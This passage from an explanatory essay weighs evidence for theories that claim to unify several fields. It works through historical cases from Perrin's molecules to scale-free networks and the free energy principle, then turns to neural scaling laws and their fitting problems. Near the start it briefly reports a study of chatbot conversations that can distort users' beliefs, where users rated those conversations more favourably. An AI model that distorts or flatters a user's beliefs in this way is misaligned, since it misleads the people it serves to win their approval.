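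eggsyntax recommends showing the theory to a different model that has no memory of earlier conversations, without revealing who wrote it. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. After that, the author should publicly record a prediction that rival theories don't make, and then test it. One commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and that it matters more whether the author knows the current state of the field and has made the idea precise enough for others to use. eggsyntax largely agreed, but replied that these theories often consist of vague descriptions that cannot lead to any concrete claim about the world. The commenter is right about science in general. For a theory whose main support is that it fits several fields, though, a new prediction is one of the few things that a flexible false theory can't easily supply.

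An author's sense that a conversation went well is not much help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got more approval than average.

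When false theories are easy to fit to known findings, people can produce more of them, which lowers the prior odds that any one theory is true. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, describes people putting chatbot conversations formatted as papers into research repositories. In October 2026 arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. Suppose ten times as many false grand theories now reach a reader, but no more true ones. Prior odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 1,000, and five independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 3 each raise the theory's probability to 20% instead of 71%.

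Language models also help people find true theories, so it would be wrong to dismiss a theory just because a model helped to write it. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished physics problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. But the physicists who set those problems could check the model's work against answers they already knew, and there are no known answers for checking a theory meant to unify biology, economics and machine learning.

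*Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (4 gravitons, 2026) is a complaint by a former physicist, now a science journalist, about readers who send in breakthroughs they made with AI. For any good idea, only a few specialists could evaluate it, and someone who reads papers on the subject would know who they are, so writing to the wrong person suggests that the sender doesn't know the field. No single specialist can evaluate a theory that spans five fields, but its author can send the claim about bacteria to someone who studies bacterial metabolism and the claim about markets to a financial economist. Each can say whether the finding is well established and whether the theory would have fitted other findings in the field just as easily.

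## What past unifications show

Scientists have proposed many grand unifications, and we know how some of them turned out. We can use these cases to check whether scientists at the time could have used the four questions to tell the good theories from the bad ones.

### Thirteen routes to Avogadro's number

In 1900 it was still respectable to doubt that molecules existed. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist, thought chemistry didn't need them. If molecules exist, 32 grams of oxygen must contain a definite number of them, and very different experiments should all give that number.

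The French physicist Jean Perrin measured it with a microscope. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, starts from a glass of water that looks completely still. Tiny grains suspended in such water never stop jiggling. If molecules are knocking them about, the grains should thin out with height, as air does on a mountain. The number of grains at height h should be proportional to

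e^(−Nwh/RT),

where w is the weight of a grain in water, T is the temperature, R is a constant known from experiments on gases, and N is Avogadro's number.

Perrin used grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, with a radius of 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre. At four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last, the grain counts were in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12. Each step therefore multiplied the count by about e^(−0.71). Lifting a grain one step takes about 2.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and RT is about 2,440 joules at room temperature. So Avogadro's number, N, is 0.71 × 2,440 / (2.43 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7.1 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

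Perrin's *Les atomes* (1913) lists values of Avogadro's number from thirteen kinds of measurement, all between 60 and 75 in units of 10²². The viscosity of gases gave 62, the distribution by height of grains suspended in liquid 68.3, the grains' random displacements 68.8, the cloudiness of fluids near their critical temperature 75, the glow of hot bodies 64, and the helium that radium produces 64.

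Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number were not all independent, since four came from Brownian motion (the jiggling of suspended grains) and four from radioactivity. The Brownian values, in units of 10^22, were 65, 68.3, 68.8 and 69, which are closer to one another than to the modern 60.2. That suggests a shared error, perhaps in measuring the grains. All the methods also relied on Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, and Perrin said in his Nobel lecture that his research was based on it. But it's hard to see how this hypothesis could have made the values agree if molecules didn't exist. And according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, Perrin began his 1908 experiments without knowing that Einstein had already derived Brownian motion from the impacts of molecules.

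Grouping the related measurements leaves about six sources: gases, Brownian motion, scattered light, the glow of hot bodies, electric charge and radioactivity. Suppose that if molecules didn't exist, each of the last five would have had a one in ten chance of giving a value this close to the first. The likelihood ratio would still be 100,000. Ostwald accepted atoms in 1909.

### Why fluids and magnets agree

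Heating water in a sealed vessel makes the liquid less dense and the steam above it denser, until the two become indistinguishable at 374 °C, water's critical temperature. A magnet also has a critical temperature, above which it loses its magnetism. Just below the critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour is proportional to t^β, where t is how far the material is below its critical temperature. The strength of the magnet is also proportional to t^β. The power β is called a critical exponent.

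In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim showed that eight fluids, including neon and methane, followed nearly the same curve, with β about 1/3. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured a β of 0.335 in manganese fluoride, a crystal whose atomic magnets line up along one axis. The best calculations now give 0.326 for both kinds of material.

Fluids and crystals have very different parts, so this agreement needed explaining. Kenneth Wilson did so in 1971 with a method called renormalisation, building on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's:

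1. Divide the material into small blocks and replace each block with its average.
2. Work out how the blocks affect one another.
3. Combine them into larger blocks and repeat.

Most details of the material, such as the shape of its molecules, matter less at each step. If the influence of a detail halves each time, ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth. But the distance from the critical temperature, t, grows. For fluids and one-axis magnets, it roughly triples whenever the width of the blocks doubles. Doubling the width also halves the size of the material's fluctuations, measured in blocks. So tripling t must halve the size of the fluctuations, which is therefore proportional to t^(−ν), with ν = log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

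The theory also predicts which materials should not match, because the exponents depend on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of whatever is becoming ordered. If atomic magnets can point in any direction, β should be about 0.37, and measurements agree. If they can point only along one axis and the material is two-dimensional, β should be 1/8, and measured values in crystals made of nearly separate layers are close to that. The predictions are precise enough to reveal small conflicts. In superfluid helium, an exponent calculated in 2019 differs slightly from one measured on the Space Shuttle in 1992, but the difference is far larger than the stated errors allow.

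So a unification can hold even if the systems share no mechanism. But physicists accepted this one because they could calculate why the differences between the materials stop mattering. Anyone who claims that the differences between organisms, firms and neural networks don't matter also needs an argument that explains why.

### Vortex atoms and Eddington's numbers

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms are rings of whirling motion in the ether, a fluid that physicists thought filled space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such a ring would last forever in a fluid without friction, which would explain why atoms are permanent. Rings knotted in different ways would be different elements, and their vibrations would produce each element's characteristic colours of light. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because it left little to adjust, since the laws of motion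 fixed everything else once the fluid was moving.

Hardly anyone could calculate anything from the vortex theory of atoms. Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying knots, but nobody could derive sodium's spectrum or oxygen's atomic weight from one. J. J. Thomson showed in 1883 that up to six vortices could circle one another stably, and tried to connect this with the number of bonds an atom can form. Kelvin never managed to prove that the rings were stable, and eventually gave the theory up. It had agreed with several fields only qualitatively. Any theory of atoms had to make them lasting and varied, so the vortex theory's success in doing this had a likelihood ratio near 1.

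Arthur Eddington had the opposite problem, because he could calculate exact numbers but had too much freedom in how he got them. An astronomer who had helped measure the bending of starlight in 1919, he wanted to unite relativity, quantum theory and cosmology by deriving the constants of physics from pure thought. In 1929 he argued that the inverse of the fine-structure constant must be the number of independent entries in a symmetrical 16-by-16 table, which is 16 × 17 / 2, or 136. Measurements pointed to about 137. Eddington soon found a reason to add one, and the magazine *Punch* called him "Sir Arthur Adding-One". The measured value is now about 137.036, which is not a whole number.

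Eddington also derived the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's from the equation 10x² − 136x + 1 = 0. The ratio of its two solutions is 1,847.6, which is within 1% of the measured value of 1,836.2, but nobody had a good independent reason to use this equation.

In 1931 Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler published a parody in a serious German journal that "derived" the temperature of absolute zero as −(2 × 137 − 1), or −273 degrees. The number 137 comes from the strength of electromagnetism. It can't explain 273, which depends on the Celsius scale and so on people's choice to base that scale on the freezing and boiling of water. The parody worked much like the test with invented findings, because if this style of reasoning could produce a number where no real connection existed, its other successes were weak evidence.

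### Catastrophe theory

In the 1970s some mathematicians thought they had found a general theory of sudden change. René Thom studied systems that settle at the low points of a smooth landscape, like a ball in a valley, while outside conditions slowly reshape the landscape. With up to four such conditions, the resting points typically appear or disappear in only seven ways, which Thom called elementary catastrophes.

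The most popular is the cusp. Its resting points x satisfy

x³ − ax − b = 0,

where a and b are the outside conditions. Suppose a is 3. While b is between −2 and 2, there are two stable resting points. If the system is at the lower one and b rises past 2, that point disappears and the system jumps from −1 to 2. It jumps back only after b has fallen below −2.

Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied the cusp catastrophe to a dog that suddenly attacks or runs away as its rage and fear change. Zeeman and others also applied it to stock market crashes, nerve impulses and riots at Gartree prison. In each case, pressure built slowly and the change came abruptly.

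In a 1977 *Nature* article, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications, arguing that modellers had put numbers on quantities nobody knew how to measure, relied on unjustified assumptions, and made vague or wrong predictions. For example, it isn't obvious what smooth landscape a prison is settling into. Thom's theorem also lets people bend and stretch the axes, so if nobody has fixed a scale for rage, a modeller can make a cusp fit almost any data with a jump in it.

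The mathematics of catastrophe theory was correct, and it worked well where physicists could measure the variables. Light reflected inside a coffee cup forms a bright curve with a cusp, and Michael Berry and others used the theory to calculate the fine pattern of fringes around such curves. But this success in optics did not support the model of prison riots, because the theorem that the two applications shared would be true however prisoners behaved.

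### Scale-free networks

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made a more testable claim about the networks that people, computers and molecules form. In a scale-free network, the fraction of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−α), a formula called a power law. If α is 2.5, nodes with 20 links are 2.8 times as common as nodes with 30, and the ratio is the same for nodes with 2,000 and 3,000 links.

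Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recounts that Barabási and Albert found power laws in three real networks. They attributed them to preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Within a few years, many papers announced power laws in other networks. Researchers typically plotted the data on logarithmic axes and looked for a straight line, because the formula implies that

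log p = log C − α log k,

where p is the fraction of nodes with degree k and C is a constant.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, explained why a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law. They drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential curve and a log-normal curve (a bell curve for the logarithm of the quantity). All three samples looked roughly straight. The log-normal is a parabola on these axes, but a wide one bends slowly. The slope of the one they used changes only from −1.6 at a value of 15 to −2.2 at 150. Large values are also rare, so the end of the plot, where the bend would be easiest to see, contains few points.

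They proposed a three-step test instead:

1. Find the exponent that fits best, and the value above which the power law starts to hold.
2. Measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. Then generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one afresh, and measure its gap. If no more than 10% of them have a larger gap than the real data, reject the power law.
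3. Fit rival curves to the same data and compare them with the power law.

For the comparison, one takes the logarithm of each data point's probability under the power law and subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the rival. Suppose the difference averages 0.05 over 100 points and varies from point to point with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total is 5, but a total over 100 points typically varies by 0.5 × √100, which is also 5, so the test is inconclusive. With 2,500 points and the same average, the total is 125 and the typical variation only 25, which clearly favours the power law. (In the clinic, a total of 5 would have been strong evidence, because the child either had the infection or didn't. Here both curves may be wrong, and the test asks which is closer to the truth.)

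Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws. They firmly rejected a power law for seven, including earthquakes, personal wealth and the metabolic network of E. coli. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but in most cases a log-normal was also plausible. The evidence for a power law was truly convincing only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*.

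Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, then tested 928 networks from a public index covering all fields of science. They graded the different definitions of "scale-free" so that nobody could switch definitions after a failure. Only 4% of the networks met the strictest definition, and 49% met none. The log-normal fitted better in 48% of networks and the power law in 12%, with the rest undecided. The simple exponential, which allows hardly any highly connected nodes, fitted better than the power law in 41% and worse in 33%. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free, but a few biological and technological networks met the strictest definition. The procedure favoured power laws in some ways, since it compared the curves only on the part of the data where a power law fitted best.

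Defenders replied that the idea concerns what a network would become if it kept growing forever by the same rules. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) used methods from the physics of critical points to check whether smaller samples of a network change as this idea implies, and found that they do for many networks. This is a fair test, but of a different claim from the one about endless growth. Holme points out that checking that claim properly would require inferring how a network grows and then extrapolating to infinity, which is impossible if nobody recorded its growth.

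The exact exponent matters in practice because, if α is below 3, the variance of the degrees is infinite in an endless network, and a standard model implies that even a weakly infectious disease could spread widely. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, rechecked 3,440 lists of degrees from the collection that Broido and Clauset had used. For 10.6% of the lists, two standard ways of fitting a power law gave exponents on opposite sides of 3. For a network of physicists who write papers together, the estimate was about 4 or about 7, depending on how much of the data the fitting procedure could use.

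Even a perfect fit to a power law wouldn't have shown that the networks grew by preferential attachment, because other processes produce power laws too. A shared power law would therefore have been weak evidence of a shared cause, and most of the networks turned out not to follow one.

### The free energy principle

Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most ambitious current attempt to unify the study of brains and other living things. It concerns anything that remains distinct from its surroundings. Such a thing has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that statistically separates its internal states from external ones. Once the state of the blanket is known, the internal state provides no further information about the outside.

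One can then describe the inside as if it held an estimate of what is outside. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a state's probability, so it is high for improbable states, such as a fish being out of water. Variational free energy is surprisal plus a penalty for how far the estimate is from the correct one. If a state has a probability of 0.1, its surprisal is 2.3, and a penalty of 0.5 makes the free energy 2.8. On this account, perception reduces free energy by improving the estimate, and action reduces it by changing what the senses receive. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) lists applications in psychiatry, robotics, physics and economics.

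Critics say that no observation could count against the free energy principle. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, complains that key terms change meaning to suit the occasion. In one study "precision" may mean how strongly neurons respond, and in another how confident a person feels. Researchers also often choose the brain's supposed prior beliefs after seeing the behaviour they want to explain. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the principle fundamentally unscientific. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls it a tautology, but accepts that a related hypothesis about particular brain circuits could be true or false.

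Defenders accept part of this. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) describe the principle as a mathematical statement and a tool for building models. They say the resulting mechanics formalises the truism that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average". *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* reports Friston's remark that falsifiability is not a clear goal for a mathematical construct. But active inference, the theory of how organisms perceive and act, can be false, and researchers have begun to test it against rival theories. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, proposes minimal commitments that would make explanations of this kind testable.

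*Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) adds that some unfalsifiable principles are better than others. Physicists can derive motion from the rule that a quantity called action is as small as possible (strictly, that small changes of path leave it unchanged). Someone could propose instead that action is always a prime number, and rig a formula for action to make this true of any motion. Neither rule can fail, but the usual one leads to simple formulas. That simplicity is a good reason to use a principle, though it is little evidence that the principle's application to brains is correct.

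In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston appeals to renormalisation to defend describing neurons as drawing inferences. Astronomers can treat the moon as a simple sphere when they track its orbit, though not when they want to land on it. Friston argues that the description of neurons is likewise exact at a suitable scale. But Wilson's renormalisation produced exponents that measurements of magnets could have contradicted, and being allowed to describe neurons as drawing inferences doesn't produce a comparable prediction to test.

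One part of the framework is easier to test. Friston has argued that Markov blankets arise wherever things affect only their near neighbours. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, looked for them in a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete and die, and chemicals flow across their edges, so they seemed good candidates for having Markov blankets.

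Pearson first measured how much the concentration inside a spot reveals about the concentration just outside, and found 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the flow across the edge were a blanket, this figure should have dropped to about zero once the flow was known, but it rose to 0.130. Flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so someone who knows the flow and one side can work out more about the other. Knowing the concentration at the edge instead reduced the figure by only a fifth.

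A band about as thick as the spot's radius worked as a blanket around the spot, but an even thinner band worked around empty areas of the same size. The screening therefore came from how chemicals diffuse and isn't evidence that the spots were inferring anything. Pearson also constructed a free energy for the spots. As hoped, it rose before they divided and fell afterwards, but a crude measure of how far a spot's profile departed from the average did nearly the same.

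This shows how to test whether a striking fit means anything, by running the same analysis where the theory gives no reason to expect a special result. It doesn't refute the principle, because Pearson tried only a few possible blankets in one simulated system, and Friston's mathematics assumes random disturbances that the simulation lacked.

If the principle is mathematical, as its defenders reply, then observations cannot refute it. But its fit with biology, psychiatry and economics is then not evidence for it either, so each specific model needs its own evidence.

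### The cases by the four questions

| Case | What could have contradicted it | What joint agreement added | Independence | How easily a false theory could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin's molecules | Values of Avogadro's number that disagreed | A great deal, since one unknown number had to match | About six separate sources | With great difficulty |
| Critical exponents | A fluid or magnet with the wrong exponent | A great deal, since calculated numbers matched | Separate materials and measurements | With great difficulty |
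| Vortex atoms | Unstable rings or wrong spectra, if anyone could have calculated them | Little, since the matches were qualitative | Separate facts, but all known beforehand | Easily |
| Eddington's constants | Better measurements, until he adjusted the derivation | Little, since he had many formulas to choose from | One author derived them all | Easily |
| Catastrophe theory | Little in the social cases, much in optics | Little, since each use needed its own assumptions | One theorem behind every use | Easily, without fixed scales |
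| Scale-free networks | Degrees that follow another curve | Little, once researchers tested rival curves | Separate data, but the same weak method | Easily, by eye |
| Free energy principle | Nothing for the principle, much for specific models | Nothing for the principle itself | One mathematical framework throughout | Always, if it is a truism |

The questions separate these cases well, but they are much easier to answer with hindsight. In 1870 a reader could reasonably have hoped that somebody would soon calculate a spectrum from a knot. The claim about scale-free networks also did well on two of the questions, since it was definite and covered separate sets of data, but people checked it poorly.

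### Whether a false unification usually has something right

*Confirmation for a Modest Realism* (Snyder 2005) defends a weaker version of Whewell's claim. Snyder argues that even when a consilient theory turns out to be false, it has captured something about how things in nature divide into kinds, or "cut nature at its causal joints".

Before renormalisation, physicists studying critical points used theories in which each molecule or atomic magnet responds only to the average of all the others. These theories gave β as 1/2, which is wrong. They also gave fluids and magnets the same β, and fluids do belong with one-axis magnets. As Snyder would expect, the grouping survived even though the value of β was wrong, but only in part, because the theories also included magnets that belong elsewhere.

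The other cases support Snyder's argument less well. Physicists use nothing from Eddington's scheme today. The vortex theory of atoms left behind the mathematics of knots, which is correct but doesn't describe atoms. Many networks do have a few nodes with far more links than the rest, but Broido and Clauset found the broader claim, that networks in general form one kind, to be wrong. Snyder could answer that none of these theories was truly consilient, since none correctly explained a new class of facts without adjustment. That seems fair, but the argument then applies only to theories that have already passed a demanding test.

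Defenders could also rescue any theory by looking afterwards for something it got right, so they should say beforehand which grouping would survive if the details failed. Even then, the part that survives may not be the part people rely on. For example, the worry that diseases could spread however weakly infectious they were depended on the exact exponent, and the general observation that some people have many contacts does not support it.

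### Why there is no reliable success rate

We can't use the cases above to estimate how often theories that unify several fields turn out to be true, a rate that could replace the guess of 1 to 100 in the running example. Two of the cases are clear successes, but anyone could raise the proportion of successes by adding Darwin's theory and plate tectonics, or lower it by adding more theories like Eddington's. Forgotten failures are a worse problem. People remember vortex atoms partly because Kelvin was famous, and they would probably have forgotten an equally bad theory by an obscure chemist.

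Philosophers have tried to draw lessons from such lists anyway. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Larry Laudan argued against inferring that a theory is true from its success, partly by listing past theories that he considered successful but false. Critics replied that most of these theories had never correctly predicted anything new. The rate therefore depends on what counts as success and who compiles the list.

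Even a complete list of successful theories would omit the failed ones, which we need to judge whether agreement across fields is good evidence. Saatsi (2005) discusses what the philosopher Peter Lewis called the false positives fallacy. Suppose scientists propose 10 true grand theories and 1,000 false ones, and that all the true ones but only 5% of the false ones show agreement across fields. Of the 60 theories that show it, 50 are false. A historian who studied only those 60 might conclude that such agreement is worthless, even though it multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 20. To see this, the historian would need to know about the 950 false theories that didn't show agreement.

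Broido and Clauset avoided the equivalent problem for networks by testing networks from a broad index instead of the famous examples. Historians could try something similar by listing every unifying theory proposed in a set of journals in, say, 1970, before looking up what became of each. They would still miss unpublished theories, and they would have to decide what to do with theories that are still unsettled after twenty years, like the free energy principle.

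## Scaling laws as a regularity across kinds of data

According to scaling laws, a neural network's error falls roughly as a power law as its size, training data or training computation increases, whether the data is text, images, video or mathematics. Anyone with enough computers can test such a law by training another network and checking whether its error fits the curve.

The error is usually measured as the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If the model gives the right token a probability of 40%, the loss on that token is 0.92, and at 50% it is 0.69. The size of a network is its number of parameters,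 the adjustable numbers that training sets.

### The formula and a worked prediction

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a finite network, and the third the cost of having finite data.

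In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. For Chinchilla, the size term is 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478, or 0.082, and the data term is 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658, or 0.075. Adding these to E gives a predicted loss of 1.974. Doubling both the parameters and the data takes about four times the computation and lowers the predicted loss only to 1.940.

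The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, and for a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. The best number of parameters therefore grows as computation to the power b/(a + b), which is 0.51 here, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

### From Hestness to Hoffmann

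In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks to translate, model language, classify images and recognise speech, and found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in each case. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied text in much more detail. They found that loss fell as network size to the power −0.076, as data to the power −0.095 and as optimally allocated computation to the power −0.050. Tom Henighan, Kaplan and others extended the work to images, video and mathematical problems. The exponents for size had magnitudes of about 0.07 for text, 0.13 for small images, 0.16 for mathematics and 0.24 for video. But the best network size appeared to grow as roughly the 0.7 power of computation for every kind of data.

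Hoffmann's team disagreed with Kaplan's about that number for text. With ten times the computation, Kaplan's result implied using 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's implied about 3.2 times as much of each. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes two attempts to explain the difference. One group traced it to how Kaplan's team counted the computation in the network's last layer, how long they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they tuned the training settings separately for each model size. Another group attributed much of it to Kaplan's team not counting the parameters that turn tokens into numbers.

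### The form is common, the exponents are not

The scaling curves for text, images and video have the same shape but differ in steepness. This agreement is much weaker than that between fluids and magnets, which have the same critical exponent. Knowing the exponent for text does not help predict the exponent for video, so in Myrvold's terms the two exponents carry little information about each other.

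Even for text, the exponent depends on the formula. Kaplan's team used a formula without the floor E and got an exponent of 0.076 for network size, while Hoffmann's team included E and got 0.34. The two formulas can describe nearly the same curve. In the corrected fit, with unlimited data, the loss is 2.613 for a network of 100 million parameters and 2.174 for one of a billion. A power law without a floor that passes through both points has an exponent of 0.080, close to Kaplan's 0.076. Comparing exponents between kinds of data therefore means little unless researchers used the same formula and tested similar sizes.

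The agreement on 0.7 across kinds of data probably came partly from a shared method. Henighan's team used transformers for every kind of data and trained them in much the same way as Kaplan's team had. When later researchers corrected the method for text, the figure fell to about 0.5, and the same faults probably affected the figures for images and video. Hestness's results are more independent, because that team used different designs for speech, images and text, but they concern only the form of the scaling law.

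Learning curves usually fall and then flatten, and a formula with three free parameters (a floor, a height and an exponent) can fit many curves of that shape, so each further kind of data adds only a little evidence. A correct prediction made in advance is stronger evidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes one, made by fitting a curve to models trained with the same method and at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. GPT-4's final loss was close to the prediction.

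### Why the same curve keeps appearing

Three accounts of the power law are prominent, and each leads to some further prediction about the exponents.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. If a network divides a d-dimensional space of inputs into N small regions and fits a linear approximation in each, the width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation to a smooth curve is proportional to the width squared, and the loss is proportional to the error squared, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could set the dimension in advance, and the measured exponents roughly matched the prediction.

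The account is harder to test on real text. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, while the corrected Hoffmann exponent of 0.348 implies fewer than 12. Researchers would have to settle which exponent to use before measuring the dimension, or almost any measurement could be made to fit. The account also implies that the exponents for size and data should be equal, because similar reasoning applies to the number of examples. In the corrected fit they are 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, so they agree within the error.

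Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggested instead that networks learn many separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1 + a)). If a network has room for n skills, its remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones and is proportional to n^(−a). If each skill takes the same number of parameters, the loss follows a power law in the network's parameter count. A network also needs a certain number of examples of a skill to learn it, which makes the exponent for data a/(1 + a).

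With a at 0.348, the exponent for data should be 0.258 under the skills account, well below the 0.366 in the corrected fit. Before the correction, Hoffmann's exponents were 0.339 for a and 0.285 for data. The skills account would have given 0.253 for data and the dimension account 0.339, so the skills account would have looked better. An error in fitting can therefore change which explanation fits the evidence better. Under the skills account, a network should also acquire particular abilities suddenly even while its average loss falls smoothly. Michaud's team found that as networks grew, the loss dropped abruptly on some tokens but gradually on others.

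The newest of the three accounts concerns superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued in 2025 that when features are crowded enough, loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, almost regardless of how common each feature is. They measured the overlaps in several families of open models and found roughly this 1/m pattern. If developers make networks deeper in proportion to their width, the number of parameters grows as about the cube of the width. The predicted exponent for model size is then about 1/3, close to the 0.348 from the corrected fit.

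This is the most impressive of the numerical predictions, since nobody had to adjust an exponent to get it. But if crowding alone determined the exponent, images and video should have much the same exponent as text. Henighan's team instead found lower values that differed from one another. A defender could say that features are less crowded in networks trained on images, and that the account allows other exponents when crowding is weaker. That would be convincing only if someone first measured the overlaps in those networks.

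### Fits that agree and forecasts that don't

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have Hoffmann's original data, so they recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of dots in a published graph. They found two faults in the original fit. The published exponent for data was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team also averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the fitting program stop too early. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

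Hoffmann's team had also given a very narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for how fast the best model size grows with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the graph again and got a range more than forty times as wide, centred on about 0.50. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms that the practical advice to increase model size and data together still holds.

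Forecasts are more fragile. The table applies Hoffmann's original, unrounded fit and the corrected fit to networks with 20 tokens per parameter. The first three rows are within the range of models Hoffmann's team trained, except for the smallest amount of data.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.40 | 3.44 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
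| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.74 | 1.84 |

The two curves are never much more than 1% apart in the first three rows. But the original fit predicts that a loss of 1.85 takes 240 billion parameters, while the corrected fit predicts 5.6 trillion. If data grows in proportion, the corrected fit implies about 560 times as much computation. The difference comes mainly from the floor, which is 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the corrected one. The floor is hard to estimate from small models.

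With 240 data points, statistical tests can distinguish these two fits. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that the problem remains when tests can't distinguish the fits. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten noisy data points and found two curves whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the curves differed 74.6-fold in the computation needed for the same loss. They designed this example to be ambiguous by joining two power laws. On four real sets of training runs, fits at least as good as the one from the standard procedure still differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better fitting would narrow that spread, because part of it arose from the standard procedure often missing the best fit.

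Mlodozeniec and Frei also cite a 2025 survey by Margaret Li and colleagues, who found that researchers use many different formulas, measures of error and fitting programs. Researchers often don't report which ones they used, so readers can't tell how much an exponent depends on those choices.

There is also encouraging evidence in *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*, the Marin Project's report on its Delphi suite. The project fitted a law to 81 fairly small runs and tested it on seven larger ones kept out of the fit, the largest using about 300 times the computation. A law can evidently extrapolate well when one team controls the method and trains the models for this purpose, although a good fit alone does not guarantee it.

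### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own code that the models had not trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed this loss, also called log-perplexity, as a common measure of progress that AI companies could use to agree on safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. The typical probability assigned to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

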